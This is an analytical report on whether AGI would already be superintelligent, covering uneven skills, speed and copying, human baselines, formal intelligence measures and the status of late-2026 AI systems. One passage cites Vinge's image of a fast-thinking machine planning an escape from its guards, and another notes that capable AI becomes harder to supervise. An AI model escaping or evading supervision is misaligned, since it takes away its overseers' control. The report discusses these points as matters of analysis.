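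AI Impacts (2014) argued that, because machines' skills are uneven, the first "human-level AI" will be much better than a human at many mental skills if the phrase means at least as good as a human at all of them. Such a machine may seem "very super-human". *Relative ability*, a LessWrong article, objects to the phrase "human-equivalent" for a similar reason. The phrase suggests a machine about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic, which is unlikely because computers are already far better at arithmetic.

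A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and measure the machine's skill at each in human SDs above or below the median person. Its skills follow a bell curve around their own average, with a spread of *σ*. In *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, Cook (2026) gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve as 5.015 SDs. The curve is symmetrical, so the lowest is about 2.51 SDs below the average. When the weakest task just reaches the human median, the machine's average skill is therefore:

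average = 2.51 × *σ*

If the machine's ability has a spread of 1.5 human standard deviations (SDs) across tasks, its average ability is about 3.8 SDs above the median person, a level that about one person in 12,000 reaches on any given task. If the spread is 0.5 SDs, its average is about 1.3 SDs above the median, which is good but not remarkable.

Much of this comes from the few tasks the machine does worst. Suppose AGI only has to reach the human median on 90 of the 100 tasks, so the ten worst don't count. On a bell curve, 90% of values lie above a point 1.28 SDs below the average. If the machine's skills have a spread of 1.5 human SDs, their average only needs to be 1.28 × 1.5, or about 1.9, human SDs above the human median. If all its skills improved by one human SD a year, dropping the ten worst tasks would bring AGI forward by nearly two years.

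The last column of the table assumes that the best human at each task is 5 standard deviations above the median, a level that roughly one person in 3.5 million reaches.

| Spread of the machine's skills | Tasks that must reach the median | Average skill | Tasks on which it beats the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 SDs | All 100 | 3.8 SDs | About 20 |
| 1.5 SDs | 90 | 1.9 SDs | About 2 |
| 0.5 SDs | All 100 | 1.3 SDs | None |
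| 0.5 SDs | 90 | 0.6 SDs | None |

The first machine in the table is extraordinary, but it isn't superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because it beats the best human at only a fifth of the tasks rather than virtually all of them. For it to beat the best human at every task, its weakest skill would have to rise from the human median to 5 standard deviations above it. That distance is the same whether the spread of skills is 0.5 or 1.5. If all skills improve at the same pace, uneven skills delay AGI and superintelligence equally, so the time between them doesn't change.

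The two levels come closer if their definitions treat weak tasks differently. Suppose AGI requires matching the median human on all 100 tasks, but superintelligence requires beating the best human on only 90, as a reading of "virtually all". With a spread of 1.5 SDs, the gap shrinks from 5 SDs to about 3.2. It disappears at a spread of about 4 SDs, when a machine whose worst skill was average would already beat the best human at 90% of tasks. The two levels therefore arrive together only if the machine's skills are very uneven or the definition of AGI is stricter about weak tasks than the definition of superintelligence.

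The numbers also depend on how finely we divide the tasks. Using Cook's figure for ten draws, a machine tested on ten tasks with a spread of 1.5 would average 2.3 SDs instead of 3.8, because a short list is less likely to include something the machine is terrible at. The model also treats weaknesses as independent. If one fault, such as poor vision, causes many of them, fixing it could raise all the lowest scores. Developers also tend to work on whatever their models do badly, which narrows the spread.

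AI Impacts considered a looser meaning of "human-level", in which a machine is competitive with a person overall but has some superhuman talents and lacks some human skills. It thought this meaning was hard to define usefully. A company may already pay more for a microscope than for an employee, but nobody thinks that makes the microscope a human-level intelligence.

### Speed, copies and shared memory

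A machine with no outstanding skill might still be superintelligent if it thought fast enough or there were enough copies of it. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines the first as a system with the abilities of a typical human mind but far greater speed. EA Forum defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. Its *Quality superintelligence* defines the third form as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

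The definition of the speed form mentions only a *typical* human mind, so a median-level AGI becomes superintelligent once it runs much faster than a brain, with no improvement in what it can do. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, reports that computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons. This suggests room for a large increase in thinking speed, though not necessarily a ten-million-fold one, because a machine may need many more steps for each thought.

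Bostrom's forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do itself, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind that could not solve a problem might still build a better mind that could. This is a big assumption for an average mind, because most people cannot do AI research, and it is unclear how many could learn to in a thousand years.

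Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with more or faster computers:

- taking in information and producing output faster
- thinking faster, or along more lines at once
- a much larger working memory and more accurate recall
- moving from one computer to another
- exact copying, including everything the system has learned
- sharing experiences among copies at high speed

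People cannot copy themselves, and they pass on what they know slowly, through speech and writing. A company that trained one AI accountant could run as many copies of it as its computing power allowed. *Keep the Future Human* adds that developers can merge the knowledge of separate neural networks and so transfer whole sets of skills. A reader of *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 forum post, doubted that this would go very far, because a million separately trained models probably couldn't be combined into one of the same size that did every task equally well.

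Copies of an AGI are only useful in large numbers if they are cheap. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can do what a human does at any cost from AI that can do it at a human's cost. Only the second kind would compete for ordinary jobs. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, an AGI that first cost 100 times as much as an employee would cost the same as the employee after a little over three years.

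The forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* predicts no such delay. It estimates that when the first AGI finishes training, there will be enough computing power to run about a million copies of it, and that these would probably form a collective superintelligence.

### Are a million fast average minds worth an organisation of experts?

*From AGI to ASI* requires a superintelligence to outperform a group of experts. If that group had 20,000 members, it would put in 200,000 person-years of work. A million copies of the machine, running at ten times human speed, would do ten million person-years of work in a year, so they could match that total in about a week.

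But a million copies of one average mind would not necessarily achieve as much as a city of a million people working the same hours. In a city with ordinary average ability, about 1,350 people are more than 3 standard deviations above the median at any given skill, and the best is nearly 5 above, while none of the copies is above average. On a task that most adults cannot do at all, such as designing a bridge, no copy could turn to a more skilled one for help.

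The median adult cannot design a bridge partly because they never studied engineering. A machine that matched people at learning as well as at performing could try to learn it. At 100 times human speed, 20 years of education would take about ten weeks, except for any practical training that has to happen in real time. Genewein and colleagues describe how developers could put one instance through many lifetimes of simulated or replayed experience and then copy the resulting specialist. In this way, average minds could become a workforce of trained professionals in every field.

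This is the strongest version of the argument from copying, but it assumes a demanding definition of AGI. A machine may match people's present performance while learning far more slowly than they do, as AlphaGo did. Even if it learned as fast as people do, training would bring it to the level the median person could reach, and researchers disagree about how close that is to the best human performance.

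Genewein and colleagues are more confident about the effect of numbers. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would not amount to superintelligence. But they acknowledge that running more instances does not make any one of them more intelligent, and they leave open how much a group of near-identical models can gain from working together. Human organisations benefit from dividing up work and from having members who know different things. Copies can divide up work automatically, but they need separate training or instructions to know different things. Without these differences, they are also likely to share blind spots.

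#### Work limited by the weakest skill

If a project needs many skills, being poor at one can make the whole project fail. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a failure at any of them ruins it. A machine that succeeds 99.9% of the time at nine steps and 50% of the time at the tenth completes about half of its projects. A team of experts who succeed 95% of the time at every step completes about 60%, even though the machine is better at nine of the ten steps.

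If the experts took over the machine's weak step, the success rate would rise to 94%, so people would still have a lot to contribute. *Relative ability* calls an AI "efficient" in a field when human advice no longer improves its work, and gives computer chess around 2016 as an approximate example. An AI can be strongly superhuman without being efficient if most of its decisions amaze the experts but it sometimes makes a mistake they can see.

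Nobody knows how much a machine's weakest skills will matter. A machine would be a dangerous chief executive if it could not judge whether a business partner was lying, but being average at crosswords would hardly limit it. The argument from uneven skills is most convincing if the last tasks to reach the median matter as little as crosswords.

#### Coordination

Cotra's point that one very fast researcher gets more done than a larger team also applies to copies. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times faster, but ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little faster than one. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, and usually at least as well.

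A million copies can form about 500 billion pairs, so they cannot all keep each other informed. Human organisations deal with this problem through layers of management, which are slow and lose information. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI groups might need fewer layers, because an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. The reader who doubted that models could be merged also expected the copies to have trouble understanding one another's work, and did not think a billion of them would form one coherent superintelligence.

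#### Insight

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that was only faster. He thought such a mind could still be dangerous, since a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape for every week that passed outside. But he thought "strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living.

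Speed has limits, since no amount of time would let a dog understand calculus. But the dog comparison may exaggerate those limits for people, because many ordinary people learn calculus from a textbook, although someone had to invent it first. A fast average mind might match Newton if the gap between them is mostly training and time, but if the gap is more like the one between a dog and a person, extra speed or more copies won't close it.

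Genewein and colleagues discuss a related doubt about today's AI, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mainly from human writing, so they may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones from raw observations. They think a modern model trained on just as much text, but only on science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. They add that a large group of AIs might still become superintelligent even if this barrier held each of them at about the human level. The group would have to do so by making better use of existing concepts, since none of its members could form new ones.

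Extra researchers might still compensate for problems that get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Universities need years to train that many people, but a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours if it moved computers from other work. However, the people who kept chips improving were trained specialists, and 18 times as many median adults could not have done the same work.

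### The answer under each definition of AGI

Whether AGI would already be superintelligent depends mainly on which people it has to match and whether performing poorly on a few tasks disqualifies it.

| What AGI has to match | Is one copy superintelligent? | Are many fast copies superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| The median adult on most tasks | No | Only if speed alone counts, or if they can train themselves to expert level |
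| The median adult on every task | No, though it may beat everyone at many tasks | Probably at work that divides easily and avoids its weak skills |
| The median skilled adult on most tasks | No, though no person has its range | Possibly, but not at problems that only the best people can solve |
| Top experts on essentially all tasks | Almost | Very probably |

Genewein and colleagues use a definition of AGI that requires matching the median adult on most tasks. An AGI can therefore fall below the median at its worst skills, and it may not be far above average at the rest. The case for calling it superintelligent then depends almost entirely on speed and copying. A fast mind of average ability qualifies under Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence. His 1998 definition requires a mind much smarter than the best human brains, so a fast mind that never has their ideas would not qualify.

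The argument from uneven skills depends on defining AGI as at least median human performance on every task. Legg's minimal AGI comes close to this definition, because its test would have teams of people spend months searching for an ordinary task at which the system failed. A system that passed might well be the best in the world at a fifth of all tasks, and it could change the economy or become dangerous before anybody agreed that it was AGI. It still wouldn't be an ultraintelligent machine by Good's definition, which requires far surpassing everyone at *all* intellectual activities.

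If the standard is the median skilled adult, as for Competent AGI, a single system could be an adequate lawyer, surgeon and engineer at once, though half of lawyers would still be better at law. Having all that knowledge in one system would help with problems that cross several fields, where specialists now have to pass knowledge to one another.

AGI and superintelligence nearly coincide only when AGI is defined as matching the top experts, as in Aguirre's full AGI. On the 2023 Google DeepMind scale, a system that equals the best human at each task would need only a slight improvement to beat everyone. It would also reach Aguirre's own minimum for superintelligence once its developers ran many well-coordinated copies at 100 times human speed. AGI and superintelligence could then arrive within months of each other, but only because a system must cover most of the distance between average and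 top humans before this definition counts it as AGI.

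## Is there a well-defined line between the two levels?

Critics question the line between AGI and superintelligence in three ways. Some say it is vague, so many systems do not fall clearly on either side. Others say its position depends on arbitrary choices, such as which tasks to count. Still others say nothing important changes when a system crosses it.

A boundary can be blurry, depend on the comparison group, or mark no real difference, and it can have one of these faults without the others. No exact minute separates day from night, but the difference between them is real. A ten-year-old can be tall for her class and short for a basketball team, and both statements are definite. Star signs have exact dates but mark no real difference between people.

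Unless a source is named, "AGI" here means a system that matches the median person at most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" means one that clearly exceeds the best person at virtually all of them.

### A direction that becomes a border

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, has compared the term "AGI" to "the Bay Area" as a driving destination. The name is enough for a driver leaving Chicago to pick the right direction, but it no longer helps on the outskirts, where the driver needs to know which towns count. Irving still finds "superintelligence" useful for forecasting, and says in 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026) that it could arrive within two to three years.

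The essay *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* makes a similar comparison with a holiday in New York, and concludes that people argue about whether AGI exists because we are so close to it. But disagreement alone is weak evidence of closeness. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a survey about two decades ago collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence, when no machine was near human level. Now, however, people disagree about particular systems.

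Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She thinks that if AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it would have met most definitions of AGI at about the same time, and the differences between the definitions would hardly have mattered. Because AI's abilities are uneven, it may meet different definitions years apart. Toner notes that serious people announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still expected to wait a decade or more.

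Anyone can make the line precise by choosing a number, as the AI Futures Project did with its two-times rule. But the line may still be arbitrary, since somebody could equally have chosen three times.

### Choices that move the line

Suppose a system scores 90 at programming and 30 at managing staff, while the median person scores 50 at both. The system averages 60 and beats the person if the two tasks count equally, but it averages 45 and loses if management counts for three quarters of the total. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI embody incompatible values. Choosing the weights is one way those values shape a definition.

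Detailed scoring rules make such choices explicit without removing them. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, ranks systems from simple office automation up to AGI and superintelligence. The ranking uses ten abilities, including economic output and control of a body, neither of which is among the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues test. To convert a raw result *r* into a score between 0 and 1, Chojecki compares it with a lower anchor *L* and an upper anchor *U*:

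*x* = (*r* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

A raw result of 60 scores 0.2 when the lower and upper anchors are 50 and 100, but 0.67 when they are 20 and 80. Chojecki suggests a good existing AI system as the lower anchor and a team of experts as the upper one. If somebody updated the lower anchor every year, a system could drop a level without getting any worse.

#### One person or many

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that "super-human" can mean better than the average person, the average expert, any individual human, or all of humanity together. The last two standards can differ greatly. Nobody can design an airliner alone, so a system that produced a mediocre but airworthy design would outperform every individual and still do worse than Boeing. Genewein and colleagues define ASI by comparison with the best that a large group can achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the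 ideal size. They chose this high standard partly to avoid distinguishing one AI from a collection of copies.

#### With or without tools

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of chess. Language models are mediocre at it, but one with internet access could download a chess engine and beat any human. A person could download the same engine, so the model is superhuman at chess only if it may use tools and the person may not. If both may use them, the model is roughly equal to anyone with a laptop.

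Better tools also raise the human standard over time, which is why Genewein and colleagues limit their imagined experts to the technology and knowledge of 2010. Nobody can run that comparison, because experts cannot forget what they have learned since. The closest real evidence is what research fields achieved during the 2010s, but those fields used new tools as soon as they appeared. For AGI, they refer to the median performance of "today's humans", a standard that will eventually need a fixed date too.

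Definitions based on work also set a standard that changes over time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the value of automated tasks to fall and people to move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. Suppose AI can do 60% of all work, measured by its value, and the price of that work then falls by 90%. If nothing else changes, those tasks now make up only 13% of the total value. The AI no longer meets a definition that requires it to do "most economically valuable work", even though its abilities have not changed.

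#### Typical or worst case

In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that normally beats professionals. He slowly surrounded one of its groups of stones while playing elsewhere on the board as a distraction, a danger most human players would have seen. Another program had found this weakness by searching for ways to win. The Go program was superhuman in typical games but played worse than an amateur when an opponent exploited this weakness.

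In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) rejects worst-case standards because adding one task that a system fails is enough to change the verdict. Rejecting them is reasonable when describing general ability, but less so when assessing security, where an opponent chooses the task. People also have bad worst cases, as optical illusions and confidence tricks show, so a fair comparison would search just as hard for the weaknesses of human champions.

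#### Little room at the top

People already do some tasks almost perfectly. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%, so a perfect system could score only about one percentage point higher. However, the human score depends heavily on how people took the test.

### How well do researchers measure people?

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests of answering questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave a score but not the number of people tested. Only one report mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

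They then tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten of these tests. Each participant saw some images for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked, and read some questions before seeing the image and others only afterwards. Each question had two possible answers, and online participants got 66.9% right in the hardest condition and 81.0% in the easiest. Of the 20 models tested, 13 scored higher than people did after a glimpse of the image, but only six scored higher than people did when they knew the question beforehand and had unlimited time.

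On V\*, people got only 60.6% right even in the easiest condition, so a perfect model would lead them by 39 points instead of one. The two human scores are not strictly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions and a different answer format. Their participants also could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see. Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them take their time, because this is closest to how models take the tests, but they warn against treating the result as the limit of human ability.

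Burnell and colleagues would give people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, also covers the number of participants, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them. Without this information, readers cannot tell what "expert" means or how reliable the average is. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error of the average is nearly 7 points with five experts and 1.5 points with 100.

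Even an accurate human score may mean something different for a machine. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* gives the example of GPT-4, which passed a bar exam. People who pass usually have other skills that lawyers need, but a model can pass without them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined tests of language understanding and found no real evidence that models of the time were superhuman or that people were still better.

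Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to compare machines with the whole world's population. If a fraction *p* of all people could answer a question, its level of difficulty is:

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

With a base *B* of 10, one person in ten can answer a level-1 question and one in a hundred can answer a level-2 question. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate *p* from the results of narrower groups, such as 15-year-olds at school.

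They tested the method by having models predict a full sample's known results from those of a subgroup. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's own unadjusted results. On TIMSS, an international school test, they were wrong by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was roughly 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted results. The adjustment therefore seems to have made the estimates worse on the more international test, which is discouraging for a method meant to apply worldwide.

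The scale also ends where superintelligence begins. A question that only one of eight billion people could answer is at level 9.9. If nobody could answer a question, *p* is zero and the formula gives no finite level.

### A measure that does not mention people

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a formal measure of intelligence that needs no human baseline. An agent's score is a weighted sum of how well it does in every possible environment:

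Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, meaning anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed.
- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game of chess or a simulated factory.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it is never more than 1.
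- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight, so the simplest environments count the most.

The formula scores agents on a continuum. If an agent does slightly better in one environment and no worse in the others, its score rises slightly. The median person and the best person would each have a score, but neither score has any special status in the formula. The only natural reference point is the maximum score, which belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI. Genewein and colleagues place superintelligence somewhere below AIXI and well above AGI, but they give no exact thresholds.

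Nobody can compute the score. Finding *K* requires showing that no shorter program produces the environment, but some shorter programs may run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. The score also covers infinitely many environments. Programs can approximate AIXI with increasing accuracy, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapid growth in computing power to make steady gains in intelligence.

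The measure also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because a program can be longer in one language than in another. Formally, this is a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Translating between two such machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, which theorists often ignore, but an extra 20 bits reduces an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

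A much smaller difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only three environments:

| Environment | Program length on machine 1 | Program length on machine 2 | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Second | 2 bits | 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Third | 3 bits | 4 bits | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On machine 1, agent B outscores agent A, 0.650 to 0.588. On machine 2, agent A outscores agent B, 0.488 to 0.475, although both agents behave as before.

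Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that average performance across all computable worlds may be a poor indicator of usefulness in ours. Counting only tasks that matter to people would help, but someone would then have to choose those tasks.

### Can anyone prove that AGI is relative?

Majumdar argues that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning unless it specifies a set of tasks, how likely each one is, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. An agent then counts as AGI if it satisfies nine axioms. The most basic axiom, breadth, requires the agent to succeed on a randomly drawn task with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the permitted failure rate. Other axioms cover learning, combining skills, robustness and keeping to constraints.

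His first theorem is that an agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. He proves this by assigning all the probability first to a task the agent does well, then to one it does badly. The proof requires only that the agent is better at some tasks than at others and that the axioms' thresholds lie between its results on those two tasks. The theorem generalizes the example with programming and management.

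A related theorem is that an agent's lowest average score, over all possible weightings of a finite list of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar uses this to reject any definition that does not specify a distribution over tasks. But a system that beat the best human at every task on the list would beat them under any weighting, so the choice of weights matters only for systems that beat the best human at some tasks and not others.

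The paper's claims about fragility go further than its proofs. According to the abstract, "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can end an agent's status as AGI, but the theorem covers only changes larger than *δ*. Suppose an agent may fail 5% of tasks and currently fails 1%. It would lose its status only if about 4% of the probability moved onto tasks it fails. An arbitrarily small change is enough only for an agent already at the limit, and that is true of any cut-off.

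Another theorem is that an agent cannot be robust if some permitted change to the tasks makes it noticeably worse at some share of them, however small. The proof works only if the definition allows no exceptions. If it allows exceptions on 5% of tasks and the agent gets worse at only 1%, the agent still satisfies the axiom.

Majumdar also argues that no finite set of observations can settle whether an agent is AGI under every possible distribution. This is true for agents very close to the limit, because no test of a fixed length can reliably distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 5.0001% failure rate. Further from the limit, ordinary statistics works well. For example, an agent that failed 1% of tasks would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 random tasks without a failure.

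The last main result uses Rice's theorem, which concerns any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. According to this theorem, no program can examine the code of every program and always determine correctly whether it has the property. Majumdar treats being AGI as such a property and concludes that no procedure can certify it in every case, including one that the agent runs on itself. He infers that AI cannot safely base its self-improvement on certifying its own generality.

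This conclusion has two weaknesses. Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit for each, an examiner could run the agent on all of them. Even where no method works for every program, people can often settle the question for a particular one. Human developers improve AI without proving that it is general, and AI could do the same by testing whether each new version does better than the last.

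Majumdar calls dates for the arrival of AGI "category errors". His first theorem supports a milder conclusion, that forecasters should specify which tasks they mean.

### Criteria for judging a claim

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines which definitions are precise enough to settle a public claim that AGI has arrived, rating each as low, partial or high on five criteria.

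| Criterion | "Better than humans" at many tasks | OpenAI's charter | Google DeepMind's 2023 levels | Hendrycks and colleagues | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent evaluators would agree on a test's result | Partial | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| It requires breadth and prevents convenient choices of task | Low | Partial | High | High | High |
| It states whether the system must act autonomously | Low | Partial | High | Partial | Partial |
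| It specifies the people or standard to match | Low | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Results stay comparable over time | Low | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. A definition isn't wrong just because its author has a stake in the verdict, but the public should know about that stake.

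The paper then tests the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. A definition based on performance can support this claim if the tasks are broad enough. The charter's definition cannot settle it without evidence that AI can replace workers. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 did not support the claim under the other three definitions. The claim sounds convincing partly because it compares AI to a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but drops their requirement that AI match that adult in every domain.

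Models have improved greatly since then, so the example is more useful for demonstrating the method than for judging today's systems. One author chose the criteria, gave all the ratings and ran the test, and the paper acknowledges that independent raters have not yet tried the method. The ratings also can't be used to choose between the top-rated definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues measure a broad range of abilities and ARC-AGI measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar puzzles, but both have the same five ratings.

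The criteria suit public verdicts, but the paper accepts that other purposes need different criteria. For example, a definition meant to trigger safety precautions should allow some false alarms.

### What a vague line can still do

A vague boundary still leaves clear cases on both sides. Deep Blue was not AGI by any serious definition. A system that easily outperformed the best experts, alone or in teams, at every task anybody could think of would be superintelligent by practically any definition. But a system with uneven abilities could remain between the clear cases for years, and companies and governments would have to make decisions about it meanwhile.

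Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still a helpful word because it is far enough from today's AI to indicate a direction, as AGI was 20 years ago. A reader who shared her essay on LessWrong under the same title, *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, replied that superintelligence is not that far away in some domains, because models improve with more computing power to think with. Superintelligence, as most authors define it, requires more than superhuman ability in a few domains, but the reply suggests that uneven progress will blur this term too.

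In place of AGI, Toner recommends naming the ability that is supposed to change things:

- AI that fully automates AI research, which could cause an intelligence explosion
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent mass unemployment
- AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

Ajeya Cotra developed the idea of self-sufficient AI at the start of 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her milestone is a population of AI systems that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to run power stations, manufacture chips, and build and repair robots. She thought this might happen within five years and probably would within ten.

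Cotra's milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do, and she considers this an advantage. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether AI has reached the milestone, because people will still do a few jobs that may or may not be essential. So even a named ability can have a vague boundary. But people who disagree about whether AI has reached it have to argue about power stations and robots, which is more informative than arguing about the meaning of "general".

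Naming abilities also helps identify dangers that arrive early. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that AI might already have dangerous capabilities even though its intelligence is "jagged". Someone worried about biological weapons needs to know whether a model can help make one, and its average score across all cognitive tasks is a poor guide.

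### Is AGI a milestone at all?

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), written while people were debating whether OpenAI's o3 was already AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reaching AGI, on any definition, would not suddenly change AI's capabilities or effects. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which made the Manhattan Project's success obvious when it exploded and quickly affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have no such obvious moment and no immediate effect.

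One of their reasons is that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity and computers took decades to transform the economy, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. Demirer's finding that AI has increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software fits this account. Cotra expects much faster adoption inside the AI industry, which has few regulations and is already trying to automate its own work. She doubts that rules, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by more than a couple of years. Both views could be right, with hospitals changing slowly while AI companies change fast. If so, slow adoption elsewhere would give little protection against dangers from AI research itself.

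Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do (capability) from what people allow it to do (power). They point out that whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society would let it experiment on patients. They believe people can keep even very capable AI under supervision, and that business incentives and regulation will favour this.

Distinguishing capability from power is useful, but the two are not independent. A company has more reason to give an AI control of its computers if the AI would use them well, and Google DeepMind already lets agents run experiments with part of its computing budget. A more capable AI is also harder to supervise, even without new permissions, because reviewers may no longer understand its work.

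They also deny that superintelligence must soon follow AGI, because AI research still depends on scarce computing power, real-world data and people's willingness to try unpopular ideas. They admit they could be wrong, and they support early warning systems for self-improving AI. They think definitions of AGI do not capture that danger, because either AGI or self-improving AI could arrive long before the other. This brings them close to Toner, who puts automated AI research first on her list. They accept that some milestone in AI development might matter, but they do not think AGI is the right one.

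Finally, they argue that a system's effects depend on how people use it, so we could identify AGI only in retrospect. That is a problem for definitions based on effects, but safety precautions have to be in place before the effects occur. A town decides in advance at what river height to close a road, although one more centimetre of water changes very little. This works only if the road floods near that height. Nobody has shown that matching the median person across most tasks is similarly connected to any particular danger, so tests of the dangerous abilities themselves are a better basis for precautions.

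## Have the AI systems of 2026 reached either level?

The AI systems of late 2026 meet the loosest definitions of AGI but none of the main definitions of superintelligence. Researchers still disagree about whether these systems match the median person at most cognitive tasks, which is how this report defines AGI except when it cites a named source's definition.

The strongest public models are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies also have far more powerful internal models. Outsiders know those models mostly from results the companies choose to publish, which show much more about the models' strengths than their weaknesses.

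### Results that people had not achieved

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a known estimate. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check each step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had verified it. Experts still had to confirm that it proved the right theorem, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI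 may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed it as a proof of the classical hypothesis.

Alpöge directed Claude's work on the proof, according to his account as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He started with an easier setting, then moved to one that might let him combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Nobody knows whether Claude would have succeeded under an average mathematician's direction or with none, but no mathematician had proved the hypothesis without AI in 167 years.

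People also cannot read the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Alberto Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet know why.

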